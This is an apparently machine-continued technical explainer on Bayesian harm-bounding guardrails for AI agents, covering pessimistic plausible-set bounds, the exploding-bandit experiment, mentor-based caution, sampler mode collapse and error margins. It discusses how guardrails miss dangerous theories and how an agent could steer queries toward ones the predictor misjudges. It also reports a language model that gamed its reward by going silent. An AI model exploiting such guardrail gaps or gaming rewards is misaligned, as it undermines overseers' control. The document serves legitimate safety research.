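Proposition 3.3 applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. The proposition states that after some finite number of observations, this estimate is never below the harm probability under the true theory.

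In the proof, enough independent data gives the true theory a higher posterior than any other. From then on, another theory can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if its harm probability is higher than the true theory's.

For the deletion, the product is about 0.000001 for theory A and 0.0009 for theory B. The guardrail therefore uses B's harm probability, 0.9, and rejects the deletion. It would keep using B's harm probability until B's posterior fell to about 0.0000011. At that point, B would add only 0.000001 to the average, a hundredth of C, so this rule can be far stricter than averaging.

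The proposition does not give the number of observations needed, and nobody can check whether the true theory is already in the lead. How quickly it gets there depends on how differently the theories predict the data. The expected gain in the log of the odds from one observation z, in favour of the true theory and against a rival, is

Σ P_true(z) × ln( P_true(z) / P_rival(z) )

Suppose B is true, and the access log shows a read on half of all days under B but on only one day in ten under A. The natural log of the odds favoring B then rises by about 0.51 a day on average, so B would typically overcome odds of 999 to 1 against it in about two weeks. If the billing system reads the database only once a year, and stray reads happen once in ten years, overcoming those odds would take about five years.

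### Why the true theory rarely loses most of its weight

The oracle paper's other two bounds hold even when the data are not independent, as when an agent learns as it acts. Both use a fact about Bayes' rule that is easiest to see from the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability.

Suppose again that B is true and the log contains a read on half of all days under B and on one day in ten under A. Both theories start with a posterior of 0.5, so the reciprocal of B's posterior is 2. A day without a read lowers B's posterior to 0.357 and raises the reciprocal to 2.8. A day with a read raises the posterior to 0.833 and lowers the reciprocal to 1.2. Since B is true, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the reciprocal after one day averages 2, the same as its starting value.

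This is true in general. Let w_j be the current posterior of theory j, w* that of the true theory, and P_j(z) and P*(z) the probabilities they give to the next observation z. By Bayes' rule, the reciprocal after observing z is

Σ_j w_j P_j(z) / (w* P*(z))

To find its expected value, multiply by P*(z), the true probability of z, and add up over all z. P*(z) cancels, leaving

(1/w*) × Σ_j w_j × Σ_z P_j(z) = 1/w*

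because each theory's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the posteriors. If the true theory rules out some observation that other theories allow, that observation drops out of the sum and the expected value is lower. The reciprocal therefore never rises on average, which makes it what mathematicians call a supermartingale.

Ville's inequality applies to a quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. If the quantity starts at W, the chance that it ever reaches λ is at most W/λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with the example of such a share price. If the price had more than a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, an investor could expect a profit by buying a share and selling it at that point, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

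The reciprocal starts at 1 divided by the true theory's prior. Setting λ to 1/(δ × prior) gives the result that the other two bounds need:

chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × its prior ≤ δ

In the deletion example, B's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, which is 0.2 per cent of its prior. If B is true, the chance of its probability ever falling this far is at most about 0.2 per cent.

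This limit is the best possible in general. In the paper's example, a rival theory gives probability 1 to the first observation being a 1, while the true theory gives it probability δ. If δ and the true theory's prior are both 0.01, there is a 1 per cent chance that the true theory's posterior drops at once to about a hundredth of its prior. Later data can never restore it, because both theories predict fair coin flips from then on.

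### From the true theory's weight to a bound on harm

Proposition 4.3 follows almost immediately. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

true harm probability ≤ largest (posterior × harm probability) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

The largest product of posterior and harm probability across all theories is at least as large as the true theory's product. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior is at least δ times its prior. When this holds, dividing the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior gives at least the true harm probability.

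Proposition 4.5 uses a plausible set instead. The guardrail ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α has nothing to do with the limit in the Scientist AI rule.) If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

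true harm probability ≤ highest harm probability in the plausible set

The true theory's posterior stays at or above δ times its prior, and so above α, with that probability. Because a combined posterior cannot exceed 1, the true theory then always qualifies for the set. The highest harm probability in the set is therefore at least the true one.

In the deletion example, B ranks second and the combined posterior of A and B is 1. B therefore enters the set when α is 0.001 or less, and the guardrail rejects the deletion because B's harm probability is 0.9.

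The next table applies both bounds to the deletion, with α set just below δ times the prior of 0.5.

| δ | Limit on α | Bound from Proposition 4.3 | Bound from Proposition 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Proposition 4.3 is the weaker result. Its bound can exceed 1, in which case it gives no information at all.

In the first row, Proposition 4.5 would allow the deletion, whereas the exact average of 0.0009 would block it. At δ = 0.01, the guardrail can discard B, since evidence this misleading has less than a 1 per cent chance of arising if B is true. So a guardrail that uses the maximum is not always more cautious than one that averages. A δ of 0.01 is also too large for a C of 0.0001. If the guarantee fails with probability δ, and harm could be certain when it does, the overall probability of harm could be as high as C + δ. Reducing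 δ to 0.0001 would require an α below 0.00005, and the set would then include B.

If the true theory is in the set and the guardrail computes the maximum exactly, the guardrail does not underestimate the harm probability of any action. The kind of search described in the previous section therefore cannot find an underestimated one, however many actions the agent tries.

The rule also helps with the earlier pair of theories, "harm has occurred" and "harm is recorded as having occurred". No data can distinguish them while the recording works, but with a small enough α, both very probably stay in the set. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

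### What a small α costs

The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true theory. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the developer has to guess a lower limit for that prior. If the limit is 10^−6 and δ is 0.01, α must be below 10^−8.

The plausible set can contain at most 1/α theories, which is 100 million in this case, and any one of them can block an action. A theory with a posterior of 10^−8 and a harm probability of 0.9 adds 9 × 10^−9 to the average, about 11,000 times less than C, but it can be enough to make a pessimistic guardrail reject the action.

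The prior may be much lower than 10^−6. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised predictor whose prior for a theory is 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the program that computes the theory. A theory that needs a 1,000-bit program, about 125 characters of text, would have a prior of about 10^−301. With δ at 0.01, α would have to be below 10^−303.

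One answer is to collect safe data before relying on the guardrail. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, suggest letting a trusted mentor choose the first actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the true theory's posterior reached 0.1 this way, any α below 0.001 would be small enough for a δ of 0.01. But these data favour the true theory only over rivals that predict them less well, so they would not count against a rival that differs from it only about actions the mentor never takes.

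### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a problem small enough for exact calculation. In each episode, an agent chose one of ten options, or "arms", on each of up to 25 turns. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, which the agent knew. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. The actual reward varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. A reward above a fixed limit set off an explosion and ended the episode.

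Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists was a theory, and all had the same prior. The agent usually favoured arms with high expected rewards, and a guardrail removed any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above C. If it removed all ten, the episode ended. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail, one of which "cheated" by using the true theory.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
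|---|---|---|
| True theory ("cheating") | Near zero for small C, high at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the exact average |
| Exact average over theories | Zero for small C, frequent for larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Proposition 3.3 | Low | Low |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Low | Low, because it rejected almost every action |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to the exact average, sometimes higher and sometimes lower | Similar to the exact average, lower when deaths were higher and higher when deaths were lower |
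| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then limited by early deaths |

The first turn helps to explain why a small α was so restrictive. The explosion limit, which Bengio and colleagues set to the expected average reward of the best arm, is about 4.1. Before the agent has seen any rewards, a small α keeps all 1,024 theories in the set, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. At C = 0.1, the guardrail then passes only arms with at most two features, or about 5 per cent of arms. In about 57 per cent of episodes, none of the ten arms would pass, so the episode would end before the agent had learned anything. A guardrail using the exact average would pass any arm with up to four features, or about 38 per cent of arms, and fewer than 1 per cent of episodes would end on the first turn.

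A large α causes the opposite problem, because it can exclude the true theory. When all the theories have the same posterior, an α of 0.1 keeps only ten of them, determined by how the program breaks ties. The true theory would be missing from the set 99 per cent of the time. A 99 per cent guarantee that the set includes the true theory would require an α below about 0.00001.

The underestimates mentioned in the previous section come from a separate run of 10,000 episodes with random choices, no rejections and no explosions. With a large α, the guardrail's estimates were usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of one half, even though it often overestimated harm overall.

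This is probably because an action with an even chance of causing an explosion has an average reward close to the limit of 4.1, while a typical arm averages only 2.5. A few theories chosen almost arbitrarily will tend to put a dangerous arm's average reward closer to the typical value than it is. The share of all estimates that are high enough is therefore a poor measure of a guardrail's safety, because most of those estimates are not for dangerous actions.

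The experiment does not settle whether the maximum is better than the average. With intermediate values of α, the pessimistic guardrail sometimes had fewer deaths and a higher reward than the averaging one, and sometimes more deaths and a lower reward. The test also suited averaging unusually well, because the program drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which made the exact average correct by construction. Pessimism is meant for cases in which the true theory starts with much less weight than it deserves, and the experiment included no such cases.

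### If the true theory has no prior weight

All three bounds assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. If it is not on the list, its posterior is zero whatever the data, and no value of α will include it in the set.

The probabilities of the remaining theories may not even converge. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior weight make one side more likely than the other. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 90 per cent and the other gives it 10 per cent. The odds are 6,561 to 1 in favour of the first theory when there have been four more heads than tails, and 6,561 to 1 in favour of the second when there have been four more tails than heads. Both situations will keep recurring for ever. If only one of the theories predicts harm and α is 0.001, that theory will repeatedly leave and rejoin the plausible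 set, and the guardrail's decisions will change with it.

According to the paper, if the data are independent and the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions of the data are closest to the true theory's. This only partly addresses the problem, because a theory can predict access logs almost perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone deletes the database.

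A developer can address this more directly by including more theories. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world model that a computer could in principle simulate, which would make it safe to assume that the true theory is on the list. But the priors must add up to 1, so the more theories a developer includes, the smaller the prior of a typical theory becomes, and the smaller α has to be. The guardrail then checks more theories that wrongly predict harm.

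Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a guardrail could use partial explanations, much as people imagine what could go wrong before they take a risk. It would then not need one theory that correctly describes the whole world. They list this as an open problem and have not derived a bound for it.

### Theories that condemn harmless actions for ever

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, theory B could be theory A plus the claim that deleting one particular old database will destroy the company's backups. B makes the same predictions as A until someone deletes that database. If B's prior was a thousandth of A's, its posterior will stay at a thousandth of A's no matter how many other databases the agent deletes safely.

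With α at 0.0001, the guardrail would block this deletion, which would prevent the only observation that could refute the theory. An averaging guardrail could make the same mistake, but not if the theory's posterior were below about 0.0001. To avoid it, the pessimistic guardrail would need a higher α, which weakens its guarantee.

The mechanism that makes pessimism safe also causes this overcaution. Cohen and Hutter study a reward-maximising agent rather than a guardrail with a harm threshold. Their agent selects world models from most to least probable until they cover a share β of the posterior, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. In the deletion example, an agent with β at 0.95 would consider only A, and β would have to be at least 0.999 for the agent to include B.

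They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers cannot describe that event. The proof takes the true world model and makes an altered copy in which all reward stops for ever once the event happens. The copy fits the data as well as the truth does until then. If it is in the agent's set, the worst-case reward from causing the event is zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks for help. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

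(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior of the true model and c is the prior of the altered copy as a fraction of w. If w is 10^−6 and c is 0.001, limiting this chance to 1 per cent requires the agent's models to cover all but 10^−11 of the posterior.

The proof also applies to harmless events, because the mathematics is the same whether an agent is deleting a vital database or a useless one for the first time. An agent cautious enough to avoid unknown disasters will therefore also avoid many useful new actions.

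### Letting a mentor try things first

Cohen and Hutter's solution is to let a mentor, such as a person or an existing safe system, act in the agent's place. Once the mentor has deleted the old database without causing harm, the theory that predicted disaster is no longer plausible, and the agent can delete similar databases itself.

The agent decides whether to ask the mentor for help by drawing one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It asks if the mentor would earn more reward in that world than the agent's own worst-case reward plus a random positive amount. It also asks whenever every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero.

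The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails a reward of one half, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. They also argue informally that people miss many patterns that are at least 99 per cent certain to be real, and that an agent with β at 0.99 could exploit them.

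*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes an agent without pessimism, which averages over all its theories and still learns to earn at least as much as its mentor. This shows that the reward guarantee comes from having a mentor, while pessimism is there for safety.

These results describe the agent's eventual behavior and put no bound on how long it takes to match its mentor. They also do not cover harm that the mentor causes. For example, if B is true, a database administrator who deletes the database to settle the question will break the billing system. The approach is useful only if the mentor knows more than the agent or can test an action safely, for instance by first making the database read-only.

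Cohen and Hutter's agent also seems to escape Plaut and colleagues' worst-case result, in which an agent has to keep asking for help to avoid catastrophe. But Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's policy both belong to sets that the agent gives prior weight to, much as Plaut and colleagues had to assume that the mentor's behaviour was learnable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on Plaut and colleagues' model and also considers an objective that adds up irreversible damage over time. This objective suits an agent that might delete many small databases better than one that could cause only a single disaster.

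### Pessimism about what a person would do

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues apply the plausible set to imitation. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for departing from a base model that predicts what people would write. If the base model averages over theories of human behaviour, it has to give some probability to things people would never do, because it cannot rule them out. An agent can then seek out those things to earn reward.

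They demonstrated this with a model playing a teacher, which earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The model learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, because the student then stayed silent too. It did this while staying within a limit on how far it could depart from the base model, which roughly corresponds to behaviour the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers go silent even that often. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the base model's to the trained model's 85 per cent of the time.

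The proposed remedy is an imitator of a person that gives each action the lowest probability that any theory in the plausible set assigns to it. Suppose one theory gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest values are 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the true theory is in the set, the imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, and an agent that has to stay close to the imitator is at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator.

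The agent asks for help less often over time, but the decline may be slow. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum. The probability could therefore fall almost as slowly as one divided by the cube root of the number of steps, which would mean about 15,000 requests in the first million steps.

The experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports their account of the problem, but it does not test their proposed solution, a pessimistic imitator, because nobody knows an efficient way to approximate one.

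### Overcaution with a known world

Uncertainty about the agent, as well as about the world, can make a guardrail overcautious. Heck and colleagues assume that the guardrail has all the relevant probabilities and lacks only information about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Their pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have made the most dangerous choices in those circumstances, while their optimistic shield assumes the safest ones.

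In the earlier two-room example, the pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have chosen the fatal option in the other room. That alone reaches the limit, so the shield blocks the fatal option in this room, even for an agent that would have stayed within the limit. The optimistic shield allows the fatal option in either room, so an agent that always chooses it is certain to die. More data about the rooms would not help, because the missing information is what the agent would do in the other room.

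### Who can compute the posterior?

The bandit experiment involved only 1,024 theories, so the exact posteriors could be computed, which is not possible for a realistic model of the world. When Bengio and colleagues announced the oracle paper, co-author Matt MacDermott anticipated the objection that obtaining the Bayesian oracle was the hard part, and he agreed with it. He described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

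Bengio replies in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that a neural network can come closer to the exact posterior with more computing power, even without more data. More computing power would then make AI systems safer, whereas in most catastrophe scenarios it makes them more dangerous. But it reduces only the error in approximating the posterior. If the data favour theory A over theory B by 999 to 1, the exact posterior probability of B is still 0.001.

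LawZero's later design, the guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI paper, uses a single predicted probability that approximates the exact average instead of the maximum. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to recognise the relevant hazards. If B's posterior were 0.0001, the average harm probability would be about 0.00009 and the rise in log-odds about 4.5. With its limit at 4.6, as in the earlier example, the Scientist AI guardrail would approve the deletion, while a pessimistic guardrail with α at 0.0001 or less would reject it.

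The single probability is much easier to compute, which may be reason enough to prefer it. According to the oracle paper, approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. To find the maximum, the guardrail must search that set for the theory that assigns harm the highest probability every time the agent proposes an action, and that theory may be one of the least probable in the set. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to propose such theories, but they list efficient search as an open problem.

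## What happens when the most cautious theory is never sampled

The pessimistic bounds use the highest harm probability from any theory in the plausible set, but in practice a guardrail can only take the maximum over the theories it has found. Missing a theory can lower this maximum but never raise it. The result is therefore a lower bound on the pessimistic estimate, but the guardrail treats it as an upper bound on the true risk.

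In the deletion example, 500 draws miss theory B 61 per cent of the time. The highest harm probability among the draws is then theory A's 0.000001, so a pessimistic guardrail approves the deletion. An averaging guardrail approves it in the same runs, because a single draw of B pushes either estimate above the threshold C. Over many runs, the sampled maximum averages about 0.35, while the maximum over the full plausible set is 0.9, and no run exceeds 0.9 to offset the misses.

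Taking the maximum helps if the sampler draws B too rarely, but not if it never draws B. Suppose a badly trained sampler draws B once in 10,000 times instead of once in 1,000. The average settles at about 0.00009 however long the sampler runs. This is just below C, so an averaging guardrail approves the deletion. A pessimistic guardrail needs to draw B only once to reject the deletion.

### How many draws it takes to find a theory

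The rule of three also works in reverse. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing a theory with posterior w at least once, the number of independent draws a sampler needs is

n ≈ 3 / w

The guardrail must be able to find any theory in the plausible set, so the lowest posterior a theory in that set can have, roughly α, determines how long the guardrail must search.

| Posterior of the theory | Draws for a 95% chance of finding it | Time at 0.1 seconds per draw |
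|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (theory B) | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| 0.00005 | 60,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10^−8 | 300 million | About a year |

The last two rows are values of α from the previous section. A smaller α gives a stronger theoretical guarantee but makes a sampler less likely to achieve it.

These figures assume that the guardrail can calculate a theory's harm probability exactly once it has drawn the theory. If it has to run one simulation of the action's consequences per draw instead, the chance that a draw shows harm from a given theory is w × h, where h is the theory's harm probability, and the number of draws needed becomes 3/(wh). For B, h is 0.9, so the number rises only from 3,000 to about 3,300. But a theory with a posterior of 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.001, which is still ten times C, would take 3 million draws.

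Simulation can also overestimate the maximum harm probability. Suppose the guardrail finds 1,000 different theories, each with a harm probability of 0.00001, and runs 500 simulations of each. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the 500,000 simulations ends in harm. If one does, the guardrail estimates its theory's harm probability as 1/500, or 20 times C, and rejects a safe action. Running 30,000 simulations per theory would largely solve this, but it would take 35 days for each proposed action.

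### Changing what the sampler looks for

A pessimistic guardrail wastes most of its draws, since drawing theory A a second time cannot change the maximum. The sampler also doesn't need to draw theories in proportion to their posteriors to find a maximum. In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low or gradually changing temperature, a method long used in optimization. A sampler at temperature T draws each theory with a probability proportional to its score raised to the power 1/T. The lower the temperature, the more the draws concentrate on the theories with the highest scores.

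Whether this helps depends on the score. The table gives the chance of drawing B for two possible scores.

| Temperature | Score is the posterior | Score is posterior × harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 96.8% |

Lowering the temperature on the posterior alone makes B a thousand times harder to find. Raising it to 2 cuts the search from 3,000 draws to about 100, but only because the example has two theories. Suppose there are also a trillion far-fetched theories, each with a posterior of 10^−18. Their combined posterior is a millionth, so ordinary sampling almost never draws one. At a temperature of 2, they make up 99.9 per cent of the draws, and B becomes about 30 times rarer than under ordinary sampling.

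Multiplying by the harm probability works much better. At a temperature of 1, this means sampling theories as if the action were already known to have done harm. In a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed training a network to sample this way. He compares it to the worst-case scenarios that sometimes come to mind and make a person hesitate before acting.

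Sampling by the product can still cause a pessimistic guardrail to miss the most cautious theory, because the product favours theories that contribute most to the average. Suppose A's harm probability were 0.00005 and B's posterior were 0.00002. A would then have the higher product, and at a temperature of 0.1 the sampler would select B only about once in 27,000 draws. If α were 0.00001, B would be in the plausible set and the guardrail should reject the deletion. Scoring theories by harm probability alone, with zero for any theory outside the set, would fix this. But a search that starts among implausible theories would then get only zero scores, which give it no direction to follow.

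### Whether trained samplers find rare theories

Scoring a theory is much easier than finding it. Bengio's post divides a network's errors into missing theories, spurious theories and slightly inaccurate probabilities. A spurious theory makes the guardrail too cautious, and training can correct inaccurate probabilities. Missing theories are the serious danger, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never sample it, so training doesn't correct the error.

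Sampling as if harm had occurred reduces this problem, but neither it nor ordinary sampling helps if the network cannot produce B at all. Suppose the network puts B's posterior at 10^−9 instead of 0.001. Ordinary sampling would need 3 billion draws to find B, while sampling by the product would need about 3,300. Once they found B, the developers could score it properly and correct the network.

Bengio suggests using a second, more exploratory sampler and making sure the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. The network could then miss only theories that people had also missed. This would help with questions about chemistry or disease, but less with the deletion, where the missing theory is a fact about one company's billing system.

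The closest tests from 2025 and 2026 measure whether trained samplers find rare, high-scoring objects, not theories that predict harm. Most use generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build an object step by step and learn to produce each one with a probability proportional to its score. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) describes a simple chain of states in which only the two ends score highly. A GFlowNet that learned from its own samples failed to converge in a reasonable number of steps. The paper proposes using a second network to explore where the first has large errors. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) instead trains several networks in sequence, each focusing on what the earlier ones left out.

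In *Mixture of GFlowNets*, Younis, Viviano, Bengio and colleagues (2026) train up to 64 networks at once and divide the search space among them. On a genome-design task with 1,024 best solutions, this method found 39 per cent of them with 64 networks. Networks trained independently found 31 per cent, and networks that shared all their updates found 20 per cent. If the one theory that predicted harm were equally likely to be any of the 1,024, the best of these searches would miss it 61 per cent of the time. That is no better than 500 ordinary draws in the deletion example.

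The results were less encouraging when the high-scoring regions were few and far apart. Adding networks did not help any of the methods, because the hard part was reaching any region at all. Younis and colleagues explain that the average number of attempts needed to reach a region is one divided by the chance of reaching it on a single attempt. If a theory takes three unlikely steps to build, each with a 1 per cent chance, a sampler needs a million attempts on average, and a fourth such step would make it 100 million. A guardrail's task is harder than that of these samplers because its target changes with every action, while theirs was fixed. One network would have to learn to find the dangerous theories for new actions.

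The usual health checks would not reveal this failure. One of them, the effective sample size, measures how evenly a sampler's draws are weighted, and its best possible score is 1. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026), a sampler that perfectly reproduced one of the target distribution's eight peaks scored 0.99 while missing 87 per cent of the distribution. Samplers trained in the ordinary way scored between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78 to 87 per cent.

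Xu instead searches for peaks separately from many starting points, estimates each peak's weight from its curvature, and checks whether the sampler ever visits it. On test problems with known answers, this method estimated the missing share to within 0.001, using 2.7 per cent of the computation needed to train the sampler. But in one case, 32 searches found only four of eight peaks, the built-in warning did not trigger, and the estimate was wrong by 0.29. Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can certify that nothing is missing, because another target could match at every point examined yet have nearly all its weight elsewhere. The method also needs a smooth landscape to climb, which theories written in words do not provide.

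### Partial theories

The partial explanations that Bengio and colleagues suggest would also make the search easier. A partial theory such as "a billing system reads from this database" specifies nothing else about the world, so many full theories are consistent with it.

Suppose B consists of a thousand theories that differ in which program reads the database and when, each with a posterior of 0.000001. Finding one particular version would take 3 million draws. With α at 0.00005, none of them would be in the plausible set. The partial theory has their combined posterior of 0.001, so it belongs in the set and takes only 3,000 draws to find.

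But a partial theory has no single harm probability. The guardrail has to average over whatever the theory leaves open, and the vaguer the theory, the more the harmless cases can dilute the harmful ones. Suppose "some program reads from this database" has a posterior of 0.1, and the program is a billing system in 1 per cent of those cases. The theory's harm probability is then about 0.009, a hundredth of B's. At the extreme, a statement that is certainly true, such as "the database exists", has the same harm probability as the exact average, so using it as the cautious theory turns the pessimistic guardrail back into an averaging one. A useful partial theory has to specify the cause of the harm and leave everything else open.

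### Margins for error

If the guardrail's estimate may be wrong, the obvious precaution is to leave a margin between the estimate and the threshold. The Scientist AI paper describes in two ways how large that margin should be.

Epistemic caution means that failures at any level ρ become vanishingly rare as training continues. One such failure is a report below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ. If ρ is 2C, or 0.0002, a report below C on any query without a failure means that the posterior probability is at most 0.0002. To keep the posterior probability below C, a guardrail would have to set ρ to C and approve only actions with reports below C/2.

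The other is a claim about intervals. If a report differs from the posterior probability by at most δ, and it lies between l + δ and h − δ, then the posterior probability lies between l and h. (This δ is the size of an error, not the failure probability in the pessimistic bounds.) A guardrail needs only the upper end, so the rule becomes

approve if report + δ ≤ C

With δ at 0.001 and C at 0.0001, the guardrail would approve an action only if the reported harm probability were −0.0009 or lower. Probabilities can't be negative, so it would reject every action. Dropping the margin would not help, because the true harm probability could then be ten times C even when the reported probability is zero. An error of 0.001 would be excellent in a weather forecast, but it is too large for this threshold.

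Margins expressed as a factor suit small probabilities better. If reported harm probabilities may be up to ten times too low, the guardrail can approve any action reported at 0.00001 or less, which includes many ordinary actions. But missing B makes the estimate 900 times too low. To cover that error, the guardrail could approve only actions reported below about one in 9 million, and it would block even a deletion that was certain to be as safe as A predicts.

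Developers also have to know how large the error in the estimated harm probability is. Bengio's post proposes measuring it from training errors, which works when probabilities are slightly inaccurate. But a theory that the sampler never draws produces no training error, so a margin based on this measurement leaves out the errors that matter most.

The Scientist AI guarantees hold over a distribution of queries, not for each query. Under the interval claim, the error may exceed δ on a share β of queries. If β is 0.001 and one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, a Predictor could misjudge every dangerous proposal and still satisfy this claim. An agent that learns which actions get through can also shift the distribution towards queries the Predictor misjudges. Bengio and colleagues compare the remaining overconfidence to confidence in a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments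 reach untested conditions.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A margin allows for errors of a known size. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the chance that the whole calculation is unsound. A risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe X only on the assumption that its argument, A, is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

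In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

Suppose a guardrail that has missed B reports 0.000001 for the deletion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of harm if it is, the harm probability becomes

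0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

This is a hundred times the reported figure and slightly above C, so the guardrail would reject the deletion without having found B. Even a report of zero would become 0.0001, the lowest estimate the correction allows.

When an estimated harm probability is close to zero, allowing for flaws in the estimate raises it, because almost every other possible value is higher. This holds even though a flaw could have made the estimate too high.

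A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is not unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite studies that imply a dosing error in 1 to 2 per cent of hospital drug administrations, and another that found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but had left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. The omitted reaction was a missed region in the sense used here, and a more precise calculation with the same model would have missed it too.

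A flaw can also go unnoticed for years. A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, but the operators could not have known that when they started the collider.

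### Setting a floor without blocking everything

A single floor for all actions achieves very little. If it is at or above the threshold C, the guardrail blocks everything, including renaming a file. If it is below C, adding it to every estimate is the same as lowering C by that amount. To be useful, the floor has to depend on how much harm the action could do if the calculation were wrong. The values below are illustrative.

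| Action | Chance of a flaw | Chance of harm if flawed | Floor | Can it pass at C = 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001 | Yes |
| Delete the database, keeping a copy that can be restored at once | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Delete the database permanently | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | No |

The agent can therefore lower the floor by changing its plan. Keeping a copy makes the deletion safer even if no one has thought of the billing system. The threshold, C, can also vary, because it is the benefit divided by the loss. If a permanent deletion were ten times as valuable, its threshold would be 0.001, well above its floor.

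For common actions, developers can estimate the floor from experience. If 300,000 independent file renames have caused no harm, then by the rule of three the harm probability is below 0.00001 with 95 per cent confidence. This limit already accounts for flaws in the guardrail's model because it comes from observed outcomes. However, it applies only to similar renames, and few companies delete important databases often enough to estimate a floor for those deletions in the same way.

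A second argument can also lower the floor if it does not depend on the first. Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, which contained three arguments: any black holes would evaporate; stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge; and the survival of very dense stars rules out neutral ones that could quickly consume the Earth. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. For the deletion, a guardrail might combine its own estimate with a direct check of which programs have permission to open the database. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both are flawed once in 10,000 times, and the floor drops from 0.0001 to 0.000001. If the check is flawed in half the cases where the estimate is, the floor falls only to 0.00005.

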